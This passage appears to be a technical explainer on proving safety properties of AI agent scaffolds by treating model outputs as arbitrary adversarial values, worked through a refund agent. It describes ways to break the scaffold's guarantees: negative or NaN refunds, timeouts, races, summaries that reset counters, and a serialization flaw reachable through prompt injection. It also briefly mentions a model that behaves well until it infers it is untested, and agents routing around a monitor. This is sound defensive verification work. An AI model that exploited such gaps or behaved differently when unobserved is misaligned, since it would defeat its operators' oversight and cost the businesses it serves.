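# Verifying agent software when the language model may return anything: demonic nondeterminism and assume-guarantee reasoning

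## What does it mean to treat a language model as an arbitrary component?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries out the choice. Formal verification means proving, with an argument a computer can check, that a program has a stated property on every possible run. Agents are hard to verify because nobody can say in advance what a large language model will return. One way around this is to assume nothing about the model. The proof treats each answer as an arbitrary value, as if an adversary had picked it, and shows that the surrounding software keeps its property whichever value arrives. Edsger Dijkstra worked out the core of this logic in the 1970s, for programs that leave some of their choices open. Moon and Varshney applied it to the software around an agent's model in *Containment Verification* (2026).

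### The scaffold and its loop

That software goes by several names. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for the part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the shipped product around it when it distinguishes the two. For verification, it is more useful to define the scaffold widely, as all the ordinary software that builds prompts, parses answers, runs tools and keeps state, because a proof has to account for all of it. The smallest system in the study, Mini-SWE-agent, has a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, while the whole collection has roughly four million lines.

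A scaffold is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

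The model returns text, which the scaffold must parse into a value the program can handle, such as an action with an amount attached. The scaffold can also check this value against rules before acting. The full cycle is prompt, answer, parse, check, act, repeat. A *model call* is one request to the model together with the parsed value that comes back. The text moves no money and deletes no files until the scaffold acts on it, so a proof about the scaffold can establish what the whole agent will do, provided the model has no other route to the outside world, which needs separate justification.

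### A refund agent

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle complaint tickets. The model can return four actions: Lookup(order), Refund(amount), Reply(text) and Done. The scaffold keeps a counter, spent, which starts at 0. It has a cap of 100 per ticket and a limit of 8 steps.

```
spent := 0;  looked_up := false;  open := true;  steps := 0
while open and steps < 8:
    steps := steps + 1
    action := model call on the history so far
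    if action is Lookup(order):
        fetch the order's record;  looked_up := true
    if action is Refund(amount):
        if looked_up and amount > 0 and spent + amount <= 100:
            pay amount;  spent := spent + amount
        else: reject
    if action is Reply(text):
        send text to the customer
    if action is Done:
        close the ticket;  open := false
    append the action and its result to the history
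```

The shop would like four things to be true of it:

- **P1.** The gross amount paid out on a ticket never exceeds 100.
- **P2.** No refund comes before a lookup.
- **P3.** A reply never depends on another customer's record.
- **P4.** Every ticket is eventually closed.

The test "amount > 0" is needed because the model may return a negative refund. Suppose the test is removed and the model returns Refund(-500). The sum of 0 and -500 is below the cap, so the scaffold accepts the action and spent becomes -500. Refund(600) then passes too, because -500 + 600 is exactly 100, and the shop has paid out 600. This is also why P1 concerns the gross amount. A sensible model would hardly ever return Refund(-500), and a programmer who writes tests with sensible models in mind may never try it, but a proof has to cover it because an amount in this program can be any whole number.

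### Why leave the weights alone?

The obvious alternative is to prove something about the model itself, for instance that it never requests a refund above 100. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the general form of such a claim. Given a network that computes a function f, a set X of admissible inputs and a desired property ψ of outputs, one must show that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. The standard version of this problem is NP-complete even for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Every known method that always reaches an answer can therefore take exponential time in the worst case. Memory is also an obstacle because the leading tools normally have to fit the network's weights, and further matrices derived from them, onto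 a single graphics processor.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round of the annual competition for such tools. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b has more than 800 times as many. The benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind language models, used two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its proposers had deliberately cut down to two or three layers. The tools only had to determine whether the label of one small picture stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit near ten million parameters. That figure is rough, since the competition's largest network is well above it, but it would have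 to be too low by a factor of ten thousand for a model like gpt-oss-120b to be within the limit.

Even if the tools did scale, a claim about a language model would range over a huge number of prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) yields 10^50 prompts of ten tokens each. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every prompt in the worst case, unless the set of prompts has a structure it can exploit. Also, much of what people want from a model can't be written as a formula ψ to prove. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language-model outputs, gives the example of harmfulness, which has no complete formal specification.

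A scaffold is easier to verify than a language model because it has named variables and visible branches. Engineers have proved properties of programs far larger than the refund loop, including the operating-system kernel seL4. Although no algorithm can settle every question about every program, an engineer needs a proof about only one program and can rewrite that program until the proof succeeds.

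*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) seems to rule even this out. It considers an agent that can run arbitrary programs on a general-purpose computer. If the agent runs some program p and then, once p finishes, a dangerous program q, predicting whether it will do harm amounts to predicting whether p ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs. With limits on context and running time, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, even when the agent's full description is known. PSPACE-complete problems are widely believed to be harder than any problem in NP.

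The theorem is about predicting which program a given agent will run. Checking whether spent + amount is at most 100 requires no such prediction, and the refund agent has no tool for running programs. The theorem does apply to a scaffold that offers the model a shell, because a filter would then have to recognise every program that behaves like a dangerous one. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that exposing a generic shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". How much anyone can prove about a scaffold depends heavily on how narrow its list of actions is.

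### Traces, safety and liveness

Proving something about every run requires a precise definition of a run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution as an infinite sequence of states s0 s1 s2 …, in which each state follows from the previous one by a single atomic step. They represent a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. Such a sequence is commonly called a *trace*. One trace of the refund agent starts with spent at 0. The agent performs a lookup and then a Refund(60), which brings spent to 60. It then attempts a second Refund(60), which the scaffold rejects, and the trace ends with Done. A property is a set of traces, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

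A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. For example, mutual exclusion requires that two processes are never inside the same protected stretch of code at once. Any violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a program terminates. No finite observation can refute it, since the good thing may still happen later. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

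Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The split is useful because the two kinds need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever.

P1 and P2 are safety properties. Once the shop has paid out 101, no later event makes P1 true again. The invariant for P1 is that spent equals the gross amount paid and is at most 100. P4 is a liveness property, and the loop above does not guarantee it, because a model that returns Reply eight times uses up the steps and leaves the ticket open. P3 does not fit the scheme, because no single trace shows whether a reply *depends* on somebody else's record. Checking P3 requires comparing two runs that differ only in that record to see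 whether the reply changes.

### The model as environment

Verification starts by separating the system, whose code the proof examines, from the environment, which the system interacts with but does not control. The environment usually includes users, networks and clocks, and here it also includes the model. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses a single external "oracle trace" to supply the model's answers along with random numbers, timestamps and the decisions of human counsellors.

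The program then contains choices that it does not make, and a proof can treat such a choice in two ways. A *demonic* choice is one the program does not control, so the proof must hold for every way of making it. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (Mamouras, 2016) gives the example of user input, about which a program can typically assume nothing because the user may act as an adversary. An *angelic* choice is assumed to be made in the program's favour, so the proof needs only one option that works. *Angelic Processes for CSP via the UTP* (Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2018) compares it to backtracking, where a search tries one branch after another and succeeds if any branch does.

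The claim that a customer who is owed 60 receives 60 is true of the refund agent if the model's choices are angelic, since the answers Lookup, Refund(60) and Done lead to that result. If the choices are demonic, the claim is false, because the model can return Done straight away. A demonstration in which the agent handles a ticket well supports only the angelic version of the claim.

The method takes the demonic reading, so it proves the property for every value the model could return. These are all the values of the type that the parser delivers, here the four actions with any order, amount or text. Verification languages write such a call as *havoc*, a statement that gives a variable an arbitrary value of its type. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) takes a similar approach, replacing the model with an arbitrary oracle function. Havoc allows strictly more behaviour, because it can give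 different answers to the same prompt, while a function must always give the same one.

Treating the model as an arbitrary component doesn't require believing that it is hostile, because the set of all possible answers also includes those of an honest model and of one that makes mistakes. It includes whatever a customer could trick the model into returning by hiding instructions in a complaint, and whatever next year's model will return, as long as the scaffold stays the same.

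If the model may return anything, we can prove only properties that hold even for its worst answers, and these may not be the ones the shop cares about most. A scaffold that rejects every action satisfies P1, P2 and P3. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies one that measured a similar problem in agents performing customer transactions. A monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and it tested runtime blocking rather than proof, but it suggests that a safe agent may get very little done.

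### Tests, probabilities and proofs

Most evidence about agents comes from testing, which covers only the runs tried, with the model and prompts used at the time. If the refund agent handles 1,000 tickets without an overpayment, that doesn't rule out an overpayment on another ticket, or after the model or prompts change.

If the 1,000 tickets were a random sample of the shop's traffic, then with 95% confidence the rate of overpayment is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 overpayments in a million tickets. *BEAVER* instead bounds the probability that a model's output meets a fixed specification, using the model's own next-token probabilities rather than a sample of its answers. Both kinds of bound hold only for a particular model and a particular set or distribution of prompts. The bound from the 1,000 tickets doesn't cover a customer who works out a wording that makes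 the model overpay, because that customer's ticket isn't a random draw from the traffic that was sampled.

A proof against an arbitrary model has no such dependence. P1 holds for the refund agent on every ticket, with every model, whatever the customer writes. Moon and Varshney therefore rank guarantees by the adversarial scenarios they cover, with tests at the bottom, distributional guarantees in the middle and universal ones on top. This ranking is fair when the property stays fixed, but in practice the property changes too. A probabilistic bound can be about the text itself, such as how often a reply leaks personal data. The universal proof covers actions, amounts and the scaffold's own state. Moon and Varshney state that it doesn't cover truthfulness or deception, so the refund agent can keep to its cap on every ticket and still send the customer an entirely false reply.

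## How is an arbitrary model call expressed and reasoned about in a program logic?

A proof about the refund agent has to calculate with a statement whose result nobody knows in advance. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced the calculus that makes this possible. It belongs to a small programming language in which a command can carry a guard, a condition that must be true before the command may run. When several guards are true at once, the program may run any of their commands. One of the paper's examples sets m to the larger of x and y:

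```
if x >= y -> m := x
 | y >= x -> m := y
fi
```

If x equals y, both guards are true, and either command gives the right answer. Dijkstra admitted to "a considerable mental resistance" to nondeterministic programs, because at the time a program that behaved differently from run to run usually meant the hardware was faulty.

The calculus works backwards from the goal. For a statement S and a condition Q, the *weakest precondition* wp(S, Q) is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which every run of S ends in a state satisfying Q. For an assignment x := E, the weakest precondition is Q with E in place of x. For example, spent ≤ 100 holds after spent := spent + a exactly when spent + a ≤ 100 held before. For two statements in sequence, wp(S; T, Q) is wp(S, wp(T, Q)), so the second statement is handled first.

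Dijkstra used this to find programs as well as check them. The weakest precondition of m := x for the goal "m is the larger of x and y" simplifies to x ≥ y, which gives the first guard in the example.

### Havoc, assume and assert

A demonic choice between statements S and T guarantees Q only if both statements do, so it needs wp(S, Q) *and* wp(T, Q). An angelic choice needs only one of them to guarantee Q, so it needs wp(S, Q) *or* wp(T, Q). *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) illustrates this with a choice between x := x + 1 and x := x + 2. To end with x = 2, the first statement must start from x = 1 and the second from x = 0. An angelic choice can reach x = 2 from either value, but no starting value guarantees it under a demonic choice, because x would have to be both 0 and 1.

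A model call is a demonic choice with one option for every value of its type, so the "and" becomes a "for all". That gives the rule for havoc:

| Statement | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| x := E | Q with E for x |
| S; T | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
| demonic choice of S or T | wp(S, Q) and wp(T, Q) |
| angelic choice of S or T | wp(S, Q) or wp(T, Q) |
| havoc x | for all v, Q with v for x |
| assume P | P implies Q |
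| assert P | P and Q |

Leino's lecture notes, *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, give the last three rules in this form. Leino's version of wp requires that no run fails an assertion and that every run that ends satisfies Q. It does not require termination, but it is enough for a safety property such as P1.

If P is false, assert P makes the run fail, so the verifier has to prove P, whereas assume P makes the verifier ignore every run in which P is false. If a scaffold's author writes "havoc a; assume a > 0" for the model call, the proof considers only positive amounts, and the verifier can prove P1 even though the scaffold has no test for negative ones. But nothing in the running program enforces the assumption, and a real model can still return -50.

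The most extreme assumption, "assume false", makes every goal provable. Dijkstra's calculus ruled this out with the "Law of the Excluded Miracle", which requires wp(S, false) to be false for every statement S. Later authors dropped the law because assumptions are useful in proofs. If a proof about an agent relies on an assumption about the model, it is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces that assumption.

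### Why verifiers use havoc for unknown code

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier translates a Dafny program into Boogie, a simpler language made for proofs, computes weakest preconditions there, and passes the resulting formula to an automatic theorem prover. Neither step looks inside a procedure when another piece of code calls it. As Leino describes the encoding, each procedure has a precondition, a list of global variables it may change, and a postcondition. Boogie replaces a call with three steps:

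```
assert the precondition;
havoc the results and the listed variables;
assume the postcondition;
```

The caller's proof therefore depends only on the specification, so it holds for any procedure body that meets the specification, even one written later. A language model is code that nobody can usefully inspect and for which nobody has a reliable specification. Its call has no precondition, an empty list of global variables and the postcondition "true", so only havoc a remains of the three steps. The empty list means that the call can't change the scaffold's memory, for example by resetting spent. Whether a real call meets these conditions is a separate question.

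A verifier treats loops similarly because it can't follow every possible number of iterations. Given an invariant J, Boogie first checks that J holds on entry. It then havocs every variable that the loop assigns and assumes J, which puts the program at the start of an arbitrary iteration. Finally, it checks that one iteration preserves J. Barnett and Leino, in *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, call this an over-approximation because the transformed program allows runs that the original doesn't. A proof about the transformed program therefore also holds for the original, but the verifier may fail to prove a true property if J is too weak.

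### Working through the refund cap

To state P1 we need the gross amount that has really left the shop, which may differ from the scaffold's counter. Let paid be that amount. It is a *ghost variable*, one that exists only for the proof. Suppose that the scaffold tests only the cap, and that the payment service ignores negative amounts. Leaving the lookup aside, one refund is then

```
havoc a;
if spent + a <= 100:
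    paid := paid + max(a, 0)
    spent := spent + a
```

The goal is paid ≤ 100. Working backwards through the assignments and then the havoc, the weakest precondition is that for all a, if spent + a ≤ 100 then paid + max(a, 0) ≤ 100, and otherwise paid ≤ 100. The most dangerous amount is the largest one that passes the test, a = 100 − spent. Substituting it simplifies the whole condition to

**J:** paid ≤ spent and paid ≤ 100.

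So a single refund is safe if spent is at least as large as paid. Two refunds in a row are safe only if J holds after the first, so we next compute the weakest precondition of the same code for J. This precondition requires, among other things, that paid ≤ spent + a for every negative a. No state satisfies this, because for any values of paid and spent, a sufficiently negative a violates the inequality. The weakest precondition is therefore false, so two arbitrary model calls are not safe from any starting state.

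The negative-refund attack is an example. If spent starts at 0, a call with a = -50 lowers it while the service pays nothing. A call with a = 150 then passes the test, and the shop pays out 150.

We find the repair the same way we found the guard x ≥ y. For the two assignments to preserve J, we need paid + max(a, 0) ≤ spent + a and paid + max(a, 0) ≤ 100. While paid equals spent, as it does at the start, this simplifies to a ≥ 0 and spent + a ≤ 100. Any refund that meets this condition also keeps the two variables equal. The refund agent's actual test, a > 0, is slightly stricter than P1 requires, since a refund of zero does no harm.

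To prove P1 for the full loop, we put "assert paid ≤ 100" directly after the payment, because P1 must hold at every moment, not only at the end. Leino's loop rule then produces the *verification condition*, the formula whose truth establishes P1. It has three parts.

1. **Entry.** J holds when paid = spent = 0, because 0 ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ 100.
2. **One round.** For all values of the variables, if J holds and the loop continues, then J holds after the round and the assertion does not fail. The havoc ranges over the four actions. Lookup, Reply and Done leave paid and spent alone. For Refund(a), the formula is

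```
paid <= spent  and  paid <= 100  and  looked_up
    and  a > 0  and  spent + a <= 100
implies
paid + a <= 100  and  paid + a <= spent + a
```

3. **Exit.** When the loop ends, J implies paid ≤ 100.

Only the second part needs an argument. Adding a to both sides of paid ≤ spent gives paid + a ≤ spent + a, and the test established that spent + a ≤ 100, so paid + a ≤ 100. A theorem prover does this sort of arithmetic almost instantly. Around 2008, Leino's verifier took 1.07 seconds on a desktop machine to check a routine that reverses a linked list, which needs a much more complicated invariant.

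The proof uses neither looked_up nor the step limit, so P1 would hold without them. It also uses nothing about a except that a is a whole number and passed the test.

### From havoc to any model

Refinement connects the program in the proof, which contains havoc, to the program the shop runs, which contains a language model call instead. A statement T *refines* a statement S if wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) for every Q. That is, if S is certain to reach a goal from some starting state, T is certain to reach it from that state too.

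Let f be a model and h the history it receives, so that the real call is a := f(h). The weakest precondition of this call for a postcondition Q is Q with f(h) substituted for a. The weakest precondition of havoc a requires Q to hold with every possible value v substituted for a. Since f(h) is one of those values, havoc's precondition implies the real call's, so the real call refines havoc. If the model samples its answers, the same argument applies to each answer it might return.

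We still have to show that refining one statement refines the program around it. This follows from *monotonicity*, a property that Dijkstra listed for every statement: if P implies Q, then wp(S, P) implies wp(S, Q). For a program `A; havoc a; B` with the goal Q, let R be wp(B, Q).

- Because the real call refines havoc, wp(havoc a, R) implies wp(a := f(h), R).
- By monotonicity of A, wp(A, wp(havoc a, R)) implies wp(A, wp(a := f(h), R)).

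The left side of the second line is the weakest precondition of the program we verified, and the right side is the weakest precondition of the program we run. For a loop, we proved that J implies the weakest precondition of the body with havoc. This implies the weakest precondition of the body with the real model, so J is also an invariant of the loop we run.

This is why the shop can replace its model without repeating the proof. Any value the real call returns must still have the right type, and the call must change nothing else. Dijkstra's version of wp also requires the call to return, because a call that hangs never reaches the goal. Leino's version allows the call to hang, which is right for P1 because an agent stuck waiting for its model pays out nothing.

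### The angel and the demon

Ralph-Johan Back introduced this notion of refinement in a 1978 doctoral thesis. The resulting *refinement calculus* treats specifications as program statements, so a programmer can start from a specification and replace it with code one step at a time. Morgan (1988), in *The specification statement*, likewise extended Dijkstra's language with statements that stand for parts of a program "yet to be developed". Havoc is the least demanding such statement, since it requires only a value of the right type. A programmer would ordinarily replace it with code during development, but in an agent it remains until the program runs, when the model supplies the value.

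Back and von Wright extend the calculus to contracts between agents, which can be people, programs, components or anything else that makes choices. They treat one agent as ours and all the others, hostile or not, as a single opponent. They also explain that a deterministic component can appear to choose freely because the information that determines its behaviour is hidden from the other components. A language model with fixed weights and a fixed random seed is deterministic, but the scaffold still cannot predict its output.

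They then read a contract as a game. The angel makes our choices, the demon makes the others, and the angel wins if the game ends in a state satisfying Q. A player who must move but has no legal move loses. Their central theorem about these games is that the angel has a winning strategy from a given state exactly when wp(S, Q) holds there. The proof goes through the program piece by piece. The angel needs a winning strategy for only one option at an angelic choice, but for every option at a demonic choice, where the proof merges the strategies into one.

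For example, let the demon choose any whole number a, and let the angel then choose whether the payment p is a or 0. The goal is 0 ≤ p ≤ 100 − spent. The weakest precondition is that, for every a, either a or 0 lies in that range, which simplifies to spent ≤ 100. One winning strategy is to pay a if it lies in the range and otherwise pay 0. This is essentially the if-test in the refund agent, so the guard of a verified scaffold is an angel's strategy that a programmer has already worked out. Always paying 0 also wins, but the customer would never get a refund. Algorithms can search for such strategies.

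### When the model has infinitely many answers

Dijkstra's treatment of loops relied on statements being *continuous*, and havoc over the natural numbers is not. A statement is continuous if, for any series of conditions C0, C1, C2 and so on in which each implies the next, whenever it is certain to make at least one of them true, there is a particular one it is certain to make true. Havoc sets x to any natural number. If Cr is the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ r, the result always satisfies one of the conditions, but no single r is large enough for every result. Dijkstra (1982) gives this argument in *The equivalence of bounded nondeterminacy and continuity* and also proves the converse, that a statement can fail to be continuous only if its choices are unbounded.

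This matters because Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop through a bound on its rounds. A starting state satisfies this precondition if, for some number k, the loop is certain to finish within k rounds. Dijkstra's chapter *On avoiding the infinite* considers a loop that counts x down to 0 if x is positive and, if x is negative, first sets it to an arbitrary positive value. Intuitively the loop always ends, but the formula guarantees termination only for x ≥ 0, because no single k is large enough for every value that a negative x could be set to.

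Dijkstra defended the formula by arguing that no program in the language could carry out "set x to any positive value" and be sure to finish. A loop that keeps adding 1 until a nondeterministic choice ends it may never finish. Back and von Wright agree that a choice among infinitely many options is hard to implement in full, but they find it perfectly acceptable in a contract, where it only describes what the other party may do. Their view suits model calls better because no computer has to execute the havoc, which represents what the proof leaves unspecified about the model.

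Accepting havoc means changing how one proves termination. Suppose a scaffold asks the model in its first round how many steps its plan needs, then counts that number n down to 0 in later rounds. Every run ends, but the usual proof needs a whole number that falls in every round and never drops below 0. No whole number can play that role before the first round, because it would have to be larger than every n the model could return. The proof can use a pair of numbers instead. The first is 1 before planning and 0 afterwards, the second is the number of steps left, and pairs are compared by the first number, then by the second. The pair (1, 0) is larger than (0, n) for every n, and a series of such pairs can't keep falling forever. Back and von Wright use ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, to prove in the same way that every play of their games ends, even when no one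 can bound its length beforehand.

Real models have a maximum answer length, so the set of possible answers is finite and continuity holds, but the resulting bound is far too large to be useful. The refund agent avoids the problem because 8 − steps falls by one each round, whatever the model returns.

Fairness assumptions raise the same difficulty. *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment* (1986) points out that a program that relies on fair choices can be translated into one that sets a variable to an arbitrary whole number. If we removed the step limit and assumed instead that the model eventually returns Done, the loop would end, but with no bound known in advance, as if the model had picked a finite number of rounds at the start.

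### Treating model calls as angelic

Programmers who build agents often want the program to find a good answer if the model can give one, which is the opposite of a worst-case guarantee. In *EnCompass*, Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025) base a programming framework on this reading, which they call "probabilistic angelic nondeterminism". The programmer writes the agent's workflow as an ordinary Python program, and the framework compiles it into a space of possible execution paths. A separate search strategy, such as tree search, then looks for a good path. In three case studies, Li and colleagues found that programmers could switch strategies and make an agent more reliable with little extra code.

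The word "probabilistic" matters because a real search can only sample and cannot rely on angelic choice. If a model handles a certain ticket correctly 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 97% chance of including at least one correct answer. The search also needs some way to recognise that answer. Under demonic nondeterminism, the ten attempts don't help, because all ten can be wrong.

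A refinement may take options away from the demon or give more to the angel. Replacing an angelic choice with an actual model takes options away from the angel, so it isn't a refinement, and a proof that relied on the angelic choice doesn't carry over. *PPDL*, a language for programs that chain several model calls, takes a third approach and treats each call as a source of uncertainty to track through the program. This gives users a measure of confidence in the result rather than a worst-case guarantee or a claim that a good path exists.

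Search also has a practical limit, because a program that abandons a path can't take back a payment it made along the way. The search therefore has to finish before the scaffold does anything visible to the outside world. If it does, the whole search is one procedure that returns a single value a, so it refines havoc a like any other model call. The shop could sample a hundred answers and pick the best by any method, and the proof of P1 would still hold.

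## When is it sound to replace a model call by an arbitrary return value?

The refinement argument covers a call that returns a value of the declared type and changes nothing else. In a running product, a request to a language model may break both conditions, because it can fail, hang or return text that the parser can't read, and the model may be able to do more than answer. Before the shop relies on its proof, it needs to know that every run of the real agent is also a run of the program with havoc. Let Real be the set of traces the deployed agent can produce and Abs the set of traces of the verified program. The proof shows that Abs ⊆ P for a property P. If Real ⊆ Abs, then Real ⊆ P.

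Abs is an over-approximation, so it may contain runs that no actual model would produce. But if a real run lies outside Abs, the proof does not cover it.

### Random, adaptive and scheming models

Most concerns about the model itself require no extra condition for soundness, because the following argument holds however the model produces its answers. A real run on one ticket yields a list of model answers, say Lookup(17), Refund(60), Refund(60), Done. In the verified program, each havoc can choose the next item on this list. Both runs start in the same state. If they agree before a model call, they receive the same answer and execute the same code, so they agree afterwards too. By induction they agree throughout, so the real run belongs to Abs.

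Moon and Varshney treat models that sample their answers the same way, fixing one outcome of all the random draws at a time. P1 holds for each outcome, so it holds with probability 1 under any distribution.

The same goes for a model that adapts to the customer's messages, or one that has read the scaffold's source code and behaves well until it infers that nobody is testing it. Such a model follows a strategy that fixes an answer for every possible history. A single run follows one branch of that strategy, and the proof already covers the list of answers along that branch.

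This reasoning considers one run at a time, so it works for P1 and P2, which a single run can violate, but not for P3, which compares two runs.

### Oracle traces

The refund agent also depends on the customer's messages, the records it fetches and the clock, so the list has to include these. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* calls this list an "oracle trace" and defines it as a finite or infinite sequence ω of responses from a countable set. Whenever the program consults anything outside itself, it takes the next element of ω, so the initial state and ω determine the whole execution. The paper's main theorem is that, for every ω, every state the execution reaches satisfies the declared invariants. Because the program is deterministic once ω is fixed, ordinary induction over steps works for each ω.

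The theorem applies even to a model that reacts to what it reads, although the definition requires that nothing in ω be a function of the program's state. This is because the theorem covers all sequences, including the one that such a model would produce in a given run.

The trace can also determine the order in which concurrent agents act, but this covers real concurrency only if the scaffold finishes each request before starting the next. In the paper's example, a system has a budget of $100,000, and one agent can spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each agent sees only its own part of the state. The budget covers either purchase alone, but if both agents buy at the same moment, the system overspends by $5,000. A single component that checks and commits proposals one at a time prevents this.

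The refund agent has the same weakness if the shop puts two workers on one ticket. Both workers read spent = 0, both approve a refund of 60, and the shop pays 120. The verified program tests and pays without interruption in each round, so Abs does not contain this run. The shop must either lock the ticket during each round or verify a program in which the workers' steps can interleave.

### Refusals, timeouts and odd numbers

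The replacement is sound only if havoc can return every result that a real call can produce. For the refund agent, havoc returns one of the four actions, but a real call can also end in a refusal, an answer cut off at the length limit, output that is not an action, or a failed connection.

Suppose the model returns "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and the parser raises an exception. The shop's supervisor program catches the exception and restarts the ticket with `spent` at 0. If the shop had already paid 100, the next refund can bring the total to 200. The proof of P1 is correct for the verified program, but that program has no exceptions or restarts.

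The fix is to add a fifth value, Invalid, and write a parser that maps every possible text and every error to one of the five. The scaffold only records an Invalid answer in the history, which adds one easy case to the proof.

Moon and Varshney include the parser and the code that connects it to the model in the trusted base, but assume only that these supply values of the action type. The parser need not interpret the model's output correctly. If the output is cut off partway through Refund(100), and the parser turns "Refund(10" into Refund(10), the customer's refund is too small, but P1 is safe because the proof also covers Refund(10).

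It is easy to get the type slightly wrong. Suppose a programmer turns the refund test around:

```
if amount <= 0 or spent + amount > 100: reject
else: pay amount;  spent := spent + amount
```

For whole numbers, this is equivalent to the original test of the amount, so the proof still holds. But Python's standard JSON parser also accepts NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number", and every such comparison with NaN is false, so a refund of NaN passes. If the payment service ignores that refund, spent still becomes NaN, and Refund(5000) passes next because NaN + 5000 > 100 is false. The original test would have rejected NaN, since it pays only if the comparisons are true. A proof about whole numbers holds for both versions, so the parser must reject anything that is not a whole number.

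The same requirement applies to the other components that the scaffold calls. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, study agents that must attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and executes the call only if the proof is valid. The proofs rely on a description D of each tool, which must over-approximate what the tool does. If an invocation with input i from state s can reach state s′, then D(i, s, s′) must hold. This includes intermediate states, partial responses, errors and timeouts.

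A timeout is dangerous for the refund agent because its code pays before it updates spent. Suppose the service pays out 60 but its confirmation gets lost, and the scaffold treats the timeout as a failed payment and skips the update. Now paid is 60 and spent is 0, which breaks the condition paid ≤ spent that the proof of P1 relies on. A refund of 100 then passes, and the total reaches 160.

Ciliberto and colleagues avoid the problem in their payment example by writing each payment into a ledger before asking the provider to make it. A retry reuses the payment's identifier, so the provider can recognise it as the same payment. Recording the payment first in the refund agent means swapping two statements, so that `spent` rises before the money leaves. If the payment then fails, the counter is too high and the customer may get less than the cap allows, but the shop never pays more than the cap.

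### What a model call can change

In the verified program, a model call changes only its result and the conversation log, a restriction that verification researchers call a *frame condition*. In the calculus of *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, obtaining an agent's proposal leaves the system's state unchanged, and only a separate step that checks the invariants can change it.

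A scaffold can violate the frame condition even when nobody attacks it. Long conversations outgrow the model's context, so many agents ask the model to summarise the history and continue from the summary. Suppose the refund scaffold then reads the amount already paid from the summary instead of keeping a separate counter. If the model writes "no refunds so far", the scaffold resets spent to 0, so the call has changed a variable that the proof assumed it could not change.

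The answer must also stay the same between the check and the payment. Ciliberto and colleagues require every input to a tool to be fixed when the call starts. Otherwise, a scaffold could read 60 from a shared file, approve that amount, and then pay 6000 because the file changed before the scaffold read it again.

An action that the scaffold permits can also break the frame. If the refund agent had a tool for writing files, the model could use it to edit the file that stores the cap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks an agent's actions against rules without assuming anything about the model's reasoning. The paper excludes rules that would let an agent modify the monitor's policy or process state, because no guarantee could hold after such an action.

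A flaw in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, shows how the frame condition can fail in ordinary library code. LangChain can save its objects as text and reload them, and it marks them with the key "lc". According to OSV's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the saving functions did not escape ordinary dictionaries that contained this key. When a program loaded such a dictionary, LangChain treated it as one of its own objects rather than plain data, which could expose secrets. The record lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. LangChain fixed it in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

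The dictionaries could come from the model. Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, points out that model output and prompt injection can influence fields such as response_metadata, and that many programs save and reload them. A model's answer could therefore be harmless when it arrived but take effect later, when the program loaded its own history. Cyata says the flaw had existed for two and a half years.

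The last line of the refund loop appends the action and its result to the history. A proof would normally assume that saving and then loading this history leaves it unchanged, so that load(save(x)) = x for every x. This was false in LangChain for dictionaries with an "lc" key. The equation is a precise statement about ordinary code, so engineers can prove it or at least test it with hostile inputs.

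### Effect exclusivity

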